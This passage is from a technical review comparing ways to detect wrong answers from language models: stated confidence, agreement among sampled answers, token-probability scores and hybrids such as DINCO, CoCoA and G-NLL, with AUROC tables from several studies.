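Finally, the experiment tested only one model, on a small set of 270 questions. By a standard formula, the AUROCs on the full set have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the remaining gap of 0.16 is too large to be noise. The gap of 0.05 on fact retrieval could easily be noise, because that subset is even smaller. The 78% share is therefore very rough, and the true figure could be 100%.

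### A second model reads the trace

Podolak and Verma also tried to find out where the stated confidence comes from. They gave the reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini and had it estimate the confidence from the trace alone. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for the confidence that DeepSeek itself had stated. They suggest that the stated confidence may be little more than a summary of the alternatives in the trace, which any competent reader could produce. (The abstract that Podolak and Verma published with the workshop version in November 2025 leaves this finding out.)

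The two AUROCs are close, so the reader separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as DeepSeek did. But the rank correlation between their confidences was only 0.57, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation, so they disagreed to some extent about which answers were doubtful. DeepSeek may therefore have used information that isn't in the text.

The reader, GPT-4o-mini, chose from a list of options to which Podolak and Verma had added the correct answer. If a trace settled on the wrong city, GPT-4o-mini could have recognised the right one in the list from its own knowledge and lowered its confidence. So 0.841 may overstate how much a reader can learn from the trace.

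A reader could also pick up on tone. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a trace contains phrases expressing confidence, they affect the confidence a model then gives. Its experiments suppressed such phrases in some traces and inserted them in others. Trace length had no consistent effect. Most estimates were close to zero, and their direction varied between models. This is some evidence against the view that tokens help simply by being compute, although the study measured how high the confidence was and not how well it ranked answers.

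### Unstated confidence can still exist inside the model

The experiment measures the percentage the model writes, so the AUROC of 0.56 at 15 tokens doesn't show whether the model has no internal signal of how reliable its answer is before it explores, or has one that doesn't reach the text. A model could represent its chance of being right quite well and still write "95%" every time, because most of the confident-sounding answers in its training data had numbers like that.

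There is some evidence for the second possibility. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's internal state just after answering predicted whether it would later abstain, even after accounting for its stated confidence and other surface measures. Intervening on that state could change the decision. This result concerns abstention rather than error, and the paper's main finding is that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found, in the activations of three open models, one direction that encodes calibration and another that encodes stated confidence. The two were orthogonal, so moving along one leaves the other unchanged. Semantic entropy probes test the same idea more directly,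 by using the hidden states from one pass to estimate the entropy of many samples.

Training can also improve a model's stated confidence without adding tokens at inference time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each training question from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and fine-tuned the model to state a percentage based on how many were correct. The preregistered version failed. In a second version, which dropped a filter on the training data, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on new questions. Since the change came after the failure, the result needs repeating. If it holds, part of the weakness of a 15-token confidence comes from how models learn to express confidence rather than from a lack of compute. The method still requires sampling, but only once, during training.

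### Longer reasoning can make stated confidence worse

Other studies have mixed results on whether more reasoning always improves stated confidence, as Podolak and Verma's result might suggest it does. Most of these studies measure calibration instead of AUROC.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 settings, which the paper attributes to slow-thinking habits such as trying another approach. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied tasks with several valid solutions and found that longer traces reduced overconfidence. Voting over several answers also improved calibration on these tasks.

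By contrast, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every reasoning depth, going from low to high reasoning raised the calibration error by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error is the average stated confidence, so these models became more confident in their wrong answers. But the selection excludes every question that models got right with extra reasoning, so the result can't show whether reasoning improved the ranking overall.

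*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the largest increase. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on statements from climate reports rose from 6% to 21.3% as its thinking budget went from 0 to 384 tokens. The task was unusual because the model had to predict how much confidence experts had attached to each statement, rather than how likely its own answer was to be right.

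These findings are all compatible with a better AUROC, since inflated confidences can still be in the right order. The studies are also difficult to compare because they control reasoning in different ways. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which links larger budgets to overconfidence, sets the budget with instructions in the prompt. An instruction to reason more may change the tone of a trace as well as its length.

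### Why one long trace may explore less

Research on accuracy suggests why the gap only partly closed. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three possible reasons why independent attempts at a problem do better than successive attempts in one context: successive attempts lack a step that combines the answers, they make the context longer, and they explore fewer solutions. Across Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, on maths and coding, the lack of exploration mattered most, as a model tends to stay close to an earlier answer in its context.

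*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reached a compatible result with the number of tokens held equal. For models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling beat Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own work and tries again. However, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons at matched budgets favoured long chains in some cases and independent samples in others.

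None of these studies measured error detection. But if one long trace covers fewer solutions than ten separate answers with the same number of tokens in total, a confidence estimate based on that trace draws on less information. This is the access explanation applied to a single pass, and it suggests using the tokens to generate alternatives directly.

### Spending the budget on alternatives

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, prompt the model to list all the plausible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 1, with "none of the above" covering whatever it can't list. Compared with asking for one answer and one confidence score, this raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.648 to 0.760 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.679 to 0.718 on open ones.

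Listing several answers with probabilities takes more tokens than stating a single confidence, so they also compared methods by the number of tokens used on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They drew up to 16 reasoning traces per question and used either plain agreement or a vote weighted by the stated probabilities. The listed distributions matched the strongest rival's best Brier score with a little over a sixth of the compute. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Votes weighted by an ordinary stated confidence did worse than plain agreement, so the benefit seems to come from asking about alternatives.

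The same prompt did badly on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. With Qwen3-4B, the AUROC fell from 0.741 for an ordinary stated confidence to 0.653, and accuracy also fell. A model can recall candidate answers to a trivia question, but it has to work through a maths problem before it can list the plausible answers. Reinforcement learning on the task raised the AUROC to 0.775.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask about each alternative separately. Their starting point is that a model may accept almost any claim about a subject it knows little about. Suppose it gives 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980, and in a separate conversation gives 60% to 1990. The two can't both be right, and the total of 120% shows that neither number deserves to be taken at face value. Their method, called DINCO, has these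 steps:

1. Generate an answer and several distractors, which are alternative answers that the model itself finds plausible.
2. Ask the model about each one separately, and take the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.
3. Divide the confidence in the main answer by the total over all the alternatives, or by 1 if the total is smaller. A separate entailment model gives less weight to distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer.
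4. Average the result with the agreement among sampled answers.

The comparison allowed ten inference calls. DINCO used five samples and five distractors, while ordinary agreement used ten samples. The table also includes the normalised confidence from step 3 on its own, without any agreement. The AUROCs were:

| Questions and model | One "is this correct?" score | Agreement, ten samples | Normalised confidence only | DINCO |
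|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

DINCO beat agreement in all six rows. With the same number of calls, DINCO used 32% more arithmetic operations than ten samples, but that can't account for the difference. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin increased the sample count to 100 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, which took 7.6 times as much compute as DINCO, agreement hardly improved and still did worse than DINCO. This is hard to reconcile with the view that sampling helps because it uses extra compute.

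This result is also a problem for the simplest form of the access explanation. A hundred samples estimate the answer distribution fairly precisely, but five samples plus five questions about the answers still did better, so the model's judgements of its answers must contain information that their frequencies don't. In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, the answer the model was most likely to generate matched the answer it rated most likely to be correct only 592 times.

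Sampling did better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models. Agreement beat the normalised confidence for both models, and the combination was only slightly better than agreement. DINCO also depends on token probabilities. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the text of the replies, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 dropped to 0.605, compared with 0.750 for plain agreement, although its calibration error was still better. For an operator with text-only access and hard factual questions, drawing ten samples was a better use of ten calls than running DINCO.

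### One trace against eight

A single trace may contain more information than the model states. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the final answer from a finished trace, adds the words "The final answer is" and lets the model complete the sentence. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones. A small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, combines this check with the trace's token probabilities.

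On five sets of maths problems, Yu and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.894 using one trace, compared with 0.878 for agreement among eight, although agreement did slightly better on two of the sets. The method added 2% to the time needed for one answer, while eight parallel samples took 2.39 times as long. When the method used the same eight traces, its AUROC rose to 0.916, so the extra samples added information that one trace lacked.

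The classifier learned from labelled answers and plain agreement did not, so the comparison is uneven. But a similar classifier trained on vote counts and token probabilities from the eight samples reached only 0.871, so training alone doesn't explain the advantage. When the re-asking step was repeated with a trace from a different question, the AUROC of that component fell from 0.834 to 0.681. With no trace at all, it was 0.734. An unrelated trace lowers the score even though it gives the model plenty of tokens to process, so the benefit depends on the content of the reasoning.

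### Newer models

There seems to be no repeat of Podolak and Verma's equal-token experiment on 2026 models. The nearest thing is a comparison with unequal budgets that favour sampling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, tested one stated confidence against the agreement of ten samples, using four models and six sets of reasoning, coding and image questions. Averaging their AUROCs over the six sets gives:

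| Model | One stated confidence | Agreement, ten samples | Sets where one pass was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.743 | 0.756 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.752 | 0.792 | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.790 | 0.734 | 6 of 6 |

One pass did better than sampling in 10 of the 24 comparisons, with about a tenth of the generation compute. Between the two Gemini generations, the average advantage of sampling shrank from 0.070 to 0.013, and for Claude it reversed. Two generations of one model family are not enough to establish a trend. The coding results also call for some caution, because programs rarely match exactly and Zhang and colleagues had to measure agreement by how similar the code looked. Still, the gap of 0.32 that Podolak and Verma found between a 15-token confidence and ten samples isn't typical of the newer models.

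Zhang and colleagues' own method improves the stated confidence by looking up how often the model was right on similar past tasks when its confidence was similar. Using one full answer and a short extra call, it matched or beat ten samples in 23 of the 24 comparisons, losing only on OlympiadBench with Qwen3.5-397B, by 0.903 to 0.919. The method draws on marked past answers, which provide information that neither more compute on the current question nor a better view of its answer distribution would supply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between samples is still the better detector on short factual lookups in the style of SimpleQA, which were not among the six sets.

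## Experiments that read two signals from the same samples

Podolak and Verma matched token counts but applied their two scores to different answers. A stricter test calculates both scores from the same samples, so a difference in compute can't explain why one detects errors better than the other.

Del and colleagues ran this test with three open reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They used 17 sets of questions, of which three were in mathematics, eight in science (a group that includes economics) and six in the humanities (a group that includes law and business). Each model answered every question ten times and stated a confidence each time. Del and colleagues then repeatedly drew K of the ten answers at random and computed three scores. If m of the K samples gave the majority answer, the scores are

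verbalized confidence = (sum of the confidences stated with the majority answer) / m,

agreement = m / K,

combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × verbalized confidence.

Suppose K is 2 and both samples answer 12, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%. Verbalized confidence is 0.85, agreement is 1 and the combined score is 0.925. On another question, one sample answers 12 with 95% confidence and the other answers 18 with 85%. If the tie is broken at random in favour of 12, verbalized confidence is 0.95, agreement is 0.5 and the combined score is 0.725. The second question has the higher verbalized confidence but the lower combined score.

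### Results with two and eight samples

The AUROCs, averaged over the three models and the tasks in each group, were:

| Tasks | Samples | Verbalized confidence | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.713 | | |
| | 2 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| | 8 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.884 |
| Science | 1 | 0.738 | | |
| | 2 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| | 8 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 1 | 0.685 | | |
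| | 2 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |
| | 8 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.770 |

With two samples in mathematics, adding agreement to verbalized confidence raised the AUROC by 0.108. This required no extra generation, since the samples already existed and a program can compare answers that are letters or numbers. Extra compute therefore can't explain the gain, so whether the two answers differ must carry information that the stated confidences lack.

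(Del and colleagues emphasise a larger gain, of 0.129, but that compares two samples with one. Averaging in a second stated confidence accounts for 0.021 of it, and comparing the answers accounts for the rest.)

In all three groups, the combined score from two samples also beat either separate score from eight. Averaging eight stated confidences without checking whether the answers match therefore uses four times as much compute as the two-sample combined score and performs worse.

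The mathematics figure needs some caution, though. The combined score gained 0.223 on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, compared with 0.044 and 0.058 on the other two mathematics tasks. The AIME result depends on very few errors, because gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of the problems right with two samples, leaving two or three wrong answers to detect. The AUROC of its verbalized confidence had a standard deviation of 0.23 across the random draws. Verbalized confidence was also unusually poor on AIME, and Del and colleagues report that a simpler prompt improved it substantially.

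Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics is 0.051, close to the 0.044 in science and 0.045 in the humanities. The gain appears in every subject, but the evidence that it is much larger in mathematics comes mostly from AIME's 60 problems.

### Stated confidence usually beats agreement

When both signals come from the same samples, verbalized confidence usually beats agreement. With two samples, it was ahead on 15 of the 17 tasks, all but AIME and law. With eight samples, agreement also won narrowly on physics and engineering, but verbalized confidence was still ahead on the other 13. If sampling helped only by revealing the answer distribution, agreement should do better than verbalized confidence.

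In law, verbalized confidence was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.585 with two samples and 0.594 with eight. The AUROC of agreement between samples rose from 0.614 to 0.668 over the same increase.

A single stated confidence also did nearly as well as agreement among eight samples in science and the humanities, trailing by 0.017 and 0.028. In mathematics it trailed by 0.081, but by less than 0.01 without AIME. These results suggest that sampling is not generally better, at least for models that write a long trace before they state a number.

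The ranking may differ for smaller models that lack this training. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. When they asked for one of five verbal labels instead, the rank correlation between the two formats was only 0.13.

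Ghosh and colleagues then compared the verbal labels with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions. They measured resolution, which is how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different scores. Agreement had about twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) but a higher calibration error. The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because the verbal label needs only one reply. But it suggests that the strong results for stated confidence in Del and colleagues' work depend on the models they chose.

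### A second answer or a second look

Del and colleagues also tried using a second pass to check the first answer. In that pass, a model read the whole reasoning trace and gave a confidence, with up to 60,000 tokens to do so. They tested three prompts for this on a subset of the tasks. The table below gives the AUROC of the best prompt in each group next to that of the combined score from two independent samples on the same tasks:

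| Tasks | Second pass rates the first trace | Second pass answers again |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.738 | 0.842 |
| Physics, health and GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.764 | 0.796 |
| Psychology, business and law | 0.718 | 0.751 |

The two uses of the second pass may have taken different numbers of tokens, so their compute is only roughly matched. Still, answering the question again was more useful than rereading the first attempt in all three groups. The access explanation gives a reason to expect this and the compute explanation doesn't, because a new sample can reveal an alternative answer that is missing from the first trace.

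### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so a great many answers have the same score. AUROC counts a tied pair as half right, which pulls the result towards 0.5. Let a be the share of correct answers on which both samples agree, and b the share of wrong answers on which they agree. The AUROC of agreement is then

½ + (a − b)/2.

The 0.706 in mathematics therefore means that agreement was about 41 percentage points more common for correct answers than for wrong ones.

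Some invented numbers show how the ties affect the combined score. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, and pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. There are three possibilities:

| Where the two samples agree | Share of pairs | Pairs ordered correctly by agreement | Pairs ordered correctly by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the correct answer | 45% | all | 69% across these two rows |
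| Only on the wrong answer | 5% | none | |
| On both or on neither (a tie) | 50% | half credit | 78% |

Agreement alone has an AUROC of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Stated confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.735. A score that follows agreement and uses stated confidence only to break ties has an AUROC of 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.84. These results are close to the measured values of 0.706, 0.734 and 0.842, although other invented numbers could fit just as well.

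The combined score works almost exactly like this tie-breaking score when K is 2. Agreement drops by half when the samples differ, so stated confidence can reverse the order only if it differs by more than 50 percentage points, which should be rare when most stated confidences are high. The combined score therefore improves on agreement almost entirely by breaking ties. In the example, its gain over stated confidence comes from the half of the pairs where agreement distinguishes the answers. Agreement orders 90% of those pairs correctly, while stated confidence orders 69% correctly.

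But stated confidences also tie, because models tend to use a few round numbers. Del and colleagues didn't directly test how much these ties matter, but they varied the weight on agreement and found nearly the same AUROC for any weight strictly between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1 and two samples, a disagreement can outweigh a difference in stated confidence of at most 5.6 percentage points. If the gain remains at that weight, most of it must come from answers whose stated confidences are nearly equal.

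That would change what the gain means, but the gain wouldn't be an artefact. Breaking ties at random leaves AUROC unchanged on average, so agreement can raise AUROC only by helping to predict which answer is correct.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured ties for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA by counting how many pairs of questions had different scores. The share was 67% for one "is this correct?" score, 73% for agreement among ten samples, 83% for agreement among a hundred, and 99.8% for DINCO, which averages agreement with normalised confidence. Going from ten samples to a hundred removed more than a third of the ties but hardly improved the AUROC, so finer-grained scores alone don't explain why DINCO did better.

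### Why the scores become more alike with more samples

Del and colleagues found that the rank correlation between agreement and verbalized confidence rose steadily with the number of samples, K, and was lower in mathematics than in other domains. They suggest that the two scores capture different information when K is small and converge on the same underlying uncertainty as K grows.

Random noise would produce the same pattern. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two samples match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the same question gets an agreement of 1 in nearly half of all pairs and 0.5 in the rest. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, also report that sampling makes scores of this kind vary considerably from run to run. Noise lowers the correlation between two measurements even when the underlying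 quantities are closely related. As K grows, both scores settle near their long-run values and the correlation rises, even though neither measures anything different.

The combined score kept most of its advantage over verbalized confidence as the number of samples rose from two to eight, so agreement does not seem to become redundant as the scores converge. The advantage fell from 0.044 to 0.037 in science and from 0.045 to 0.044 in the humanities. It fell more in mathematics, from 0.108 to 0.070, but only from 0.051 to 0.044 without AIME.

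Cancelling noise does not seem to explain the whole gain from combining agreement with stated confidence. If the two were noisy measurements of the same thing, averaging more stated confidences should help in the same way. It did help, but eight of them reached only 0.814 in mathematics, below the 0.842 from two samples with agreement. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar limit in a model trained to state better confidences. Averaging over several traces that reached the same answer removed random variation but not systematic bias.

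### Short and long reasoning at the same token cost

Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology, and compared the results at equal token counts. Agreement was much worse at detecting errors with long reasoning than with short. Verbalized confidence still detected errors well with long reasoning, and it continued to improve with more samples.

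One reason is that short traces allow more samples for the same number of tokens, so agreement has finer steps and less noise. Long reasoning may also lead more samples to the same answer, right or wrong, leaving less disagreement to measure. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Welch and colleagues instead held the sample count at ten and found that reasoning improved agreement on three of their four image tests. The reasoned answers used many more tokens, so the two results are compatible.

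An operator who needs the accuracy of long reasoning can't use short samples instead, because agreement among short samples describes a different answer distribution. The comparison mainly shows that measuring agreement across long traces takes a lot of compute, which makes the large gain from the second sample more valuable.

### Weighted votes

Another way to combine the signals is to let each sample vote for its answer with a weight equal to its stated confidence. Hobelsberger and colleagues compute the majority answer's share of the total:

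weighted agreement = (sum of the confidences stated with the majority answer) / (sum of all stated confidences).

The weighted vote's score equals ordinary agreement when every stated confidence is the same, and it equals 1 whenever all the samples give the same answer, regardless of confidence. Two matching answers with 60% confidence each get the same score as two with 99% each, whereas the equal-weight mean of agreement and stated confidence gives them 0.80 and 0.995. A weighted vote can't rank questions whose samples all agree, which is where stated confidence has the most to add.

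With five samples from a small Llama model, weighted agreement had an AUROC of 0.746 on SQuAD and 0.690 on TriviaQA, while plain consistency had 0.758 and 0.793. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a vote weighted by the model's "is this correct?" score. On TriviaQA, this vote did worse than plain agreement for all four models they compared, scoring 0.559 against 0.780 for one of them. On SimpleQA, it did slightly better for both models.

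Weighting votes by confidence also does little to improve the choice of answer. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, doing this with 16 samples raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 78.59% to 79.05%, although at least one sample was right for 87.19% of the questions. More complex combinations of signals may not carry over to new domains. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that a learned combination of six signals gave no improvement outside its training domain.

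### Combining agreement with token probabilities

Agreement can also complement token-probability confidence. A model may give a different answer in each sample while assigning high probabilities to the tokens of each one, and only agreement will detect that. It may also repeat one answer whose tokens have low probabilities, which only token probabilities will detect. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, measured how often this matters, using three models and four sets of short questions. On 21% to 42% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the questions, one type of score flagged the error and the other missed it. (Two noisy scores would differ on some answers by chance, so not all of this is complementary information.)

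Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the two signals:

uncertainty = u × (average of 1 − sᵢ over the samples),

where u is the uncertainty from the token probabilities of the answer the user sees, such as −ln p, and sᵢ is the similarity between that answer and sample i, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer has a probability of 0.5, u is 0.69. An average dissimilarity of 0.4 then gives an uncertainty of 0.28.

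They tested this on three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over the three models and computed only up to the point of rejecting half the answers.

| Task | Text probability | Agreement | CoCoA | CoCoA Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.490 | 0.481 |
| Translation | 0.379 | 0.410 | 0.507 | 0.499 |
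| Summarisation | 0.272 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.303 |

CoCoA did better than agreement alone in every row without generating any more text, because the model already computes the token probabilities when it generates the answer. The improvement was small for question answering and large for translation and summarisation, where many different texts can be equally good and low similarity between samples often doesn't mean the answer is bad.

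Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two terms and found that multiplying worked better. This is consistent with the success of the equal-weight mean, because agreement and stated confidence both range from 0 to 1, while −ln p has no upper limit and can outweigh the other term in a sum.

CoCoA's advantage over text probability, which needs only one answer, was less reliable when Hobelsberger and colleagues tested it with ten extra samples. CoCoA's AUROC was 0.014 higher on the yes/no questions of BoolQ (0.687 compared with 0.673) and 0.008 higher on SQuAD, but it was the same on TriviaQA and 0.052 lower on GSM8K. But in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), a hybrid of stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement had a higher AUROC than any of the three alone.

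CoCoA Light, in the last column of the table, scores a new answer without sampling. Vashurin and colleagues sampled answers to a set of training prompts, measured how much the answers differed, and trained a small network to predict that difference from the model's internal activations on a single greedy answer. They didn't need to know which answers were correct. Using the predicted difference kept about three quarters of CoCoA's gain over text probability in question answering, over nine tenths in translation and about three fifths in summarisation. So for these models, one pass already contained much of the useful information about how much further samples would differ, though extracting it required sampling during training.

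## Token probabilities from one answer compared with ten samples

CoCoA Light needed a trained network to predict disagreement from one pass, but token probabilities require no training because the model already computes them. If a score based on one answer's token probabilities detects errors as well as ten samples do, extra compute can't be the reason sampling worked in that setting.

Equal AUROCs alone wouldn't confirm the access explanation, though, because the two scores could flag different errors. It also matters how similarly they rank the answers and how much an operator gains by combining them.

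### First-token confidence

Gabriel and Wang compared token probabilities from one answer with ten samples on short factual questions. They calculate first-token confidence as 1 − H / ln 100, where H is the entropy over the 100 most probable tokens at the first position in a greedy answer, skipping any initial spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:".

Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, a harder set on which they got only about a quarter right. Gabriel and Wang also drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. They measured semantic agreement as the share of samples with the same meaning as the greedy answer, and first-word agreement as the share that start with the same word. The AUROCs were:

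| Questions | Model | Verbalized confidence | First-word agreement, ten samples | Semantic agreement, ten samples | First-token confidence, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.632 | 0.840 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.701 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.614 | 0.752 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| | Mistral-7B | 0.696 | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
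| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.725 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| **Mean** | | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

First-token confidence beat semantic agreement in all six rows, and it required one generated answer instead of eleven and no grouping by meaning. The difference was statistically significant in only three rows (Mistral on PopQA, and Qwen on both sets), so Gabriel and Wang claim only that their score matches semantic agreement.

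The results for first-word agreement are more telling. Counting how often ten samples start with the same word is a way of estimating roughly what the first token's probabilities give directly. The estimate did worse than the probabilities in all six rows, by about 0.07 on average, and every one of these differences was significant. This is what we'd expect if sampling is a noisy way to read a distribution that one pass already reveals. (The two don't measure exactly the same thing. A word can contain several tokens, and the sampling settings excluded unlikely words that still count towards the entropy.)

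### What the samples still add

First-token confidence and semantic agreement had correlations between 0.54 and 0.76, depending on the model and the questions. Combining the two in a logistic regression raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Gabriel and Wang conclude that the single pass captures most of the useful information in the samples.

Adding the ten samples to first-token confidence produced a gain of 0.021, not much less than first-token confidence's average lead of 0.027 over semantic agreement. If the lead is worth reporting, so is the gain. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the gain was 0.045. Ten extra answers take a lot of compute for improvements of this size, but they do contain some information that the first token lacks.

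*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also treats the two signals as complementary, and combines token probabilities from all the samples with the grouping by meaning. Even with both signals, wrong answers that a model gives confidently every time are still hard to detect. Gabriel and Wang don't expect first-token confidence to catch these errors either.

First-token entropy can also miss a disagreement that comes later in the answer. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemma-7B names the sixth president of the United States. The model assigns a probability of 0.455 to "John Quincy Adams", the correct answer, and 0.159 to "John Adams". Both answers start with "John", so the entropy at the first token doesn't include the model's uncertainty between them.

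This may be one reason first-token confidence had a smaller average lead on TriviaQA (0.016) than on PopQA (0.036). Gabriel and Wang suggest that sampling gets more information from TriviaQA's longer and more varied answers. They tested only short English answers from small open models, without reasoning, and they didn't compare their score with the probability of the whole answer.

### The probability of the whole answer

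G-NLL, the score derived from the zero-one scoring rule, covers every token in the greedy answer, so it would include the choice between the two Adamses.

Aichberger and colleagues tested it on six models, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon Mamba (7 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). The models answered each question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence.

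The rivals were five kinds of entropy computed from ten samples, including semantic entropy. Aichberger and colleagues chose the best sampling temperature for these rivals on separate questions, whereas G-NLL has no settings to tune. Averaging their results over the models and datasets gives these AUROCs:

| Answers | How answers were marked | Semantic entropy, ten samples | Discrete semantic entropy, ten samples | G-NLL, one answer |
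|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Word overlap | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.826 |
| Short phrase | Language model | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.720 |
| Full sentence | Language model | 0.574 | 0.606 | 0.617 |
| **All** | | 0.690 | 0.707 | 0.721 |

G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer type and marking method, and its overall lead was significant. So the result doesn't depend on looking only at the first token or only at small models.

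G-NLL's lead was uneven, however. On TriviaQA, it beat discrete semantic entropy by an average of 0.033, but on NQ-Open the two were practically equal, at 0.669 and 0.671. For the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, the closest of the six models to one that people would deploy, at least one sampled score beat G-NLL in every row. On full sentences, sampling led by 0.600 to 0.562. One model isn't enough to show that G-NLL's advantage disappears with size and training, but this result is a reason not to assume that the advantage carries over.

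None of the scores worked well on full sentences. Token probabilities from one answer did as well as ten samples, but neither would help much in deciding which answers to check.

Aichberger and colleagues found that the probability of a greedy answer detected errors on TriviaQA much better than the probability of a randomly sampled one. Searching for a more likely answer than the greedy one improved error detection only slightly. An operator whose product samples its answers at random may therefore need to generate a greedy answer as well to benefit from G-NLL.

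### Why averaging over tokens made it worse

Aichberger and colleagues found that averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, the usual correction for length, lowered G-NLL's AUROC in all 18 combinations. It fell by an average of about 0.01 for short phrases and 0.07 for full sentences.

Averaging may dilute the few tokens that matter. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a name, with 0.3. The tokens' negative log probabilities total 1.29 and average 0.13. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.88 each has the same average but a total of 0.51, so only the total distinguishes it from the sentence with the doubtful name.

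Another possible reason is that wrong answers tend to be longer. A total that grows with length then detects some errors through length alone, and dividing by the number of tokens removes this advantage.

Normalisation isn't always harmful. In the same experiments, it improved the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.690 to 0.703.

### Adding up several likely texts

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the single most likely text isn't enough. Their method, PRO, uses only probabilities, but it isn't a single-pass method, because it first generates ten candidate answers with a search for likely texts. It keeps the K candidates whose probability is above a threshold and computes

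PRO = −ln p_K − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p_K),

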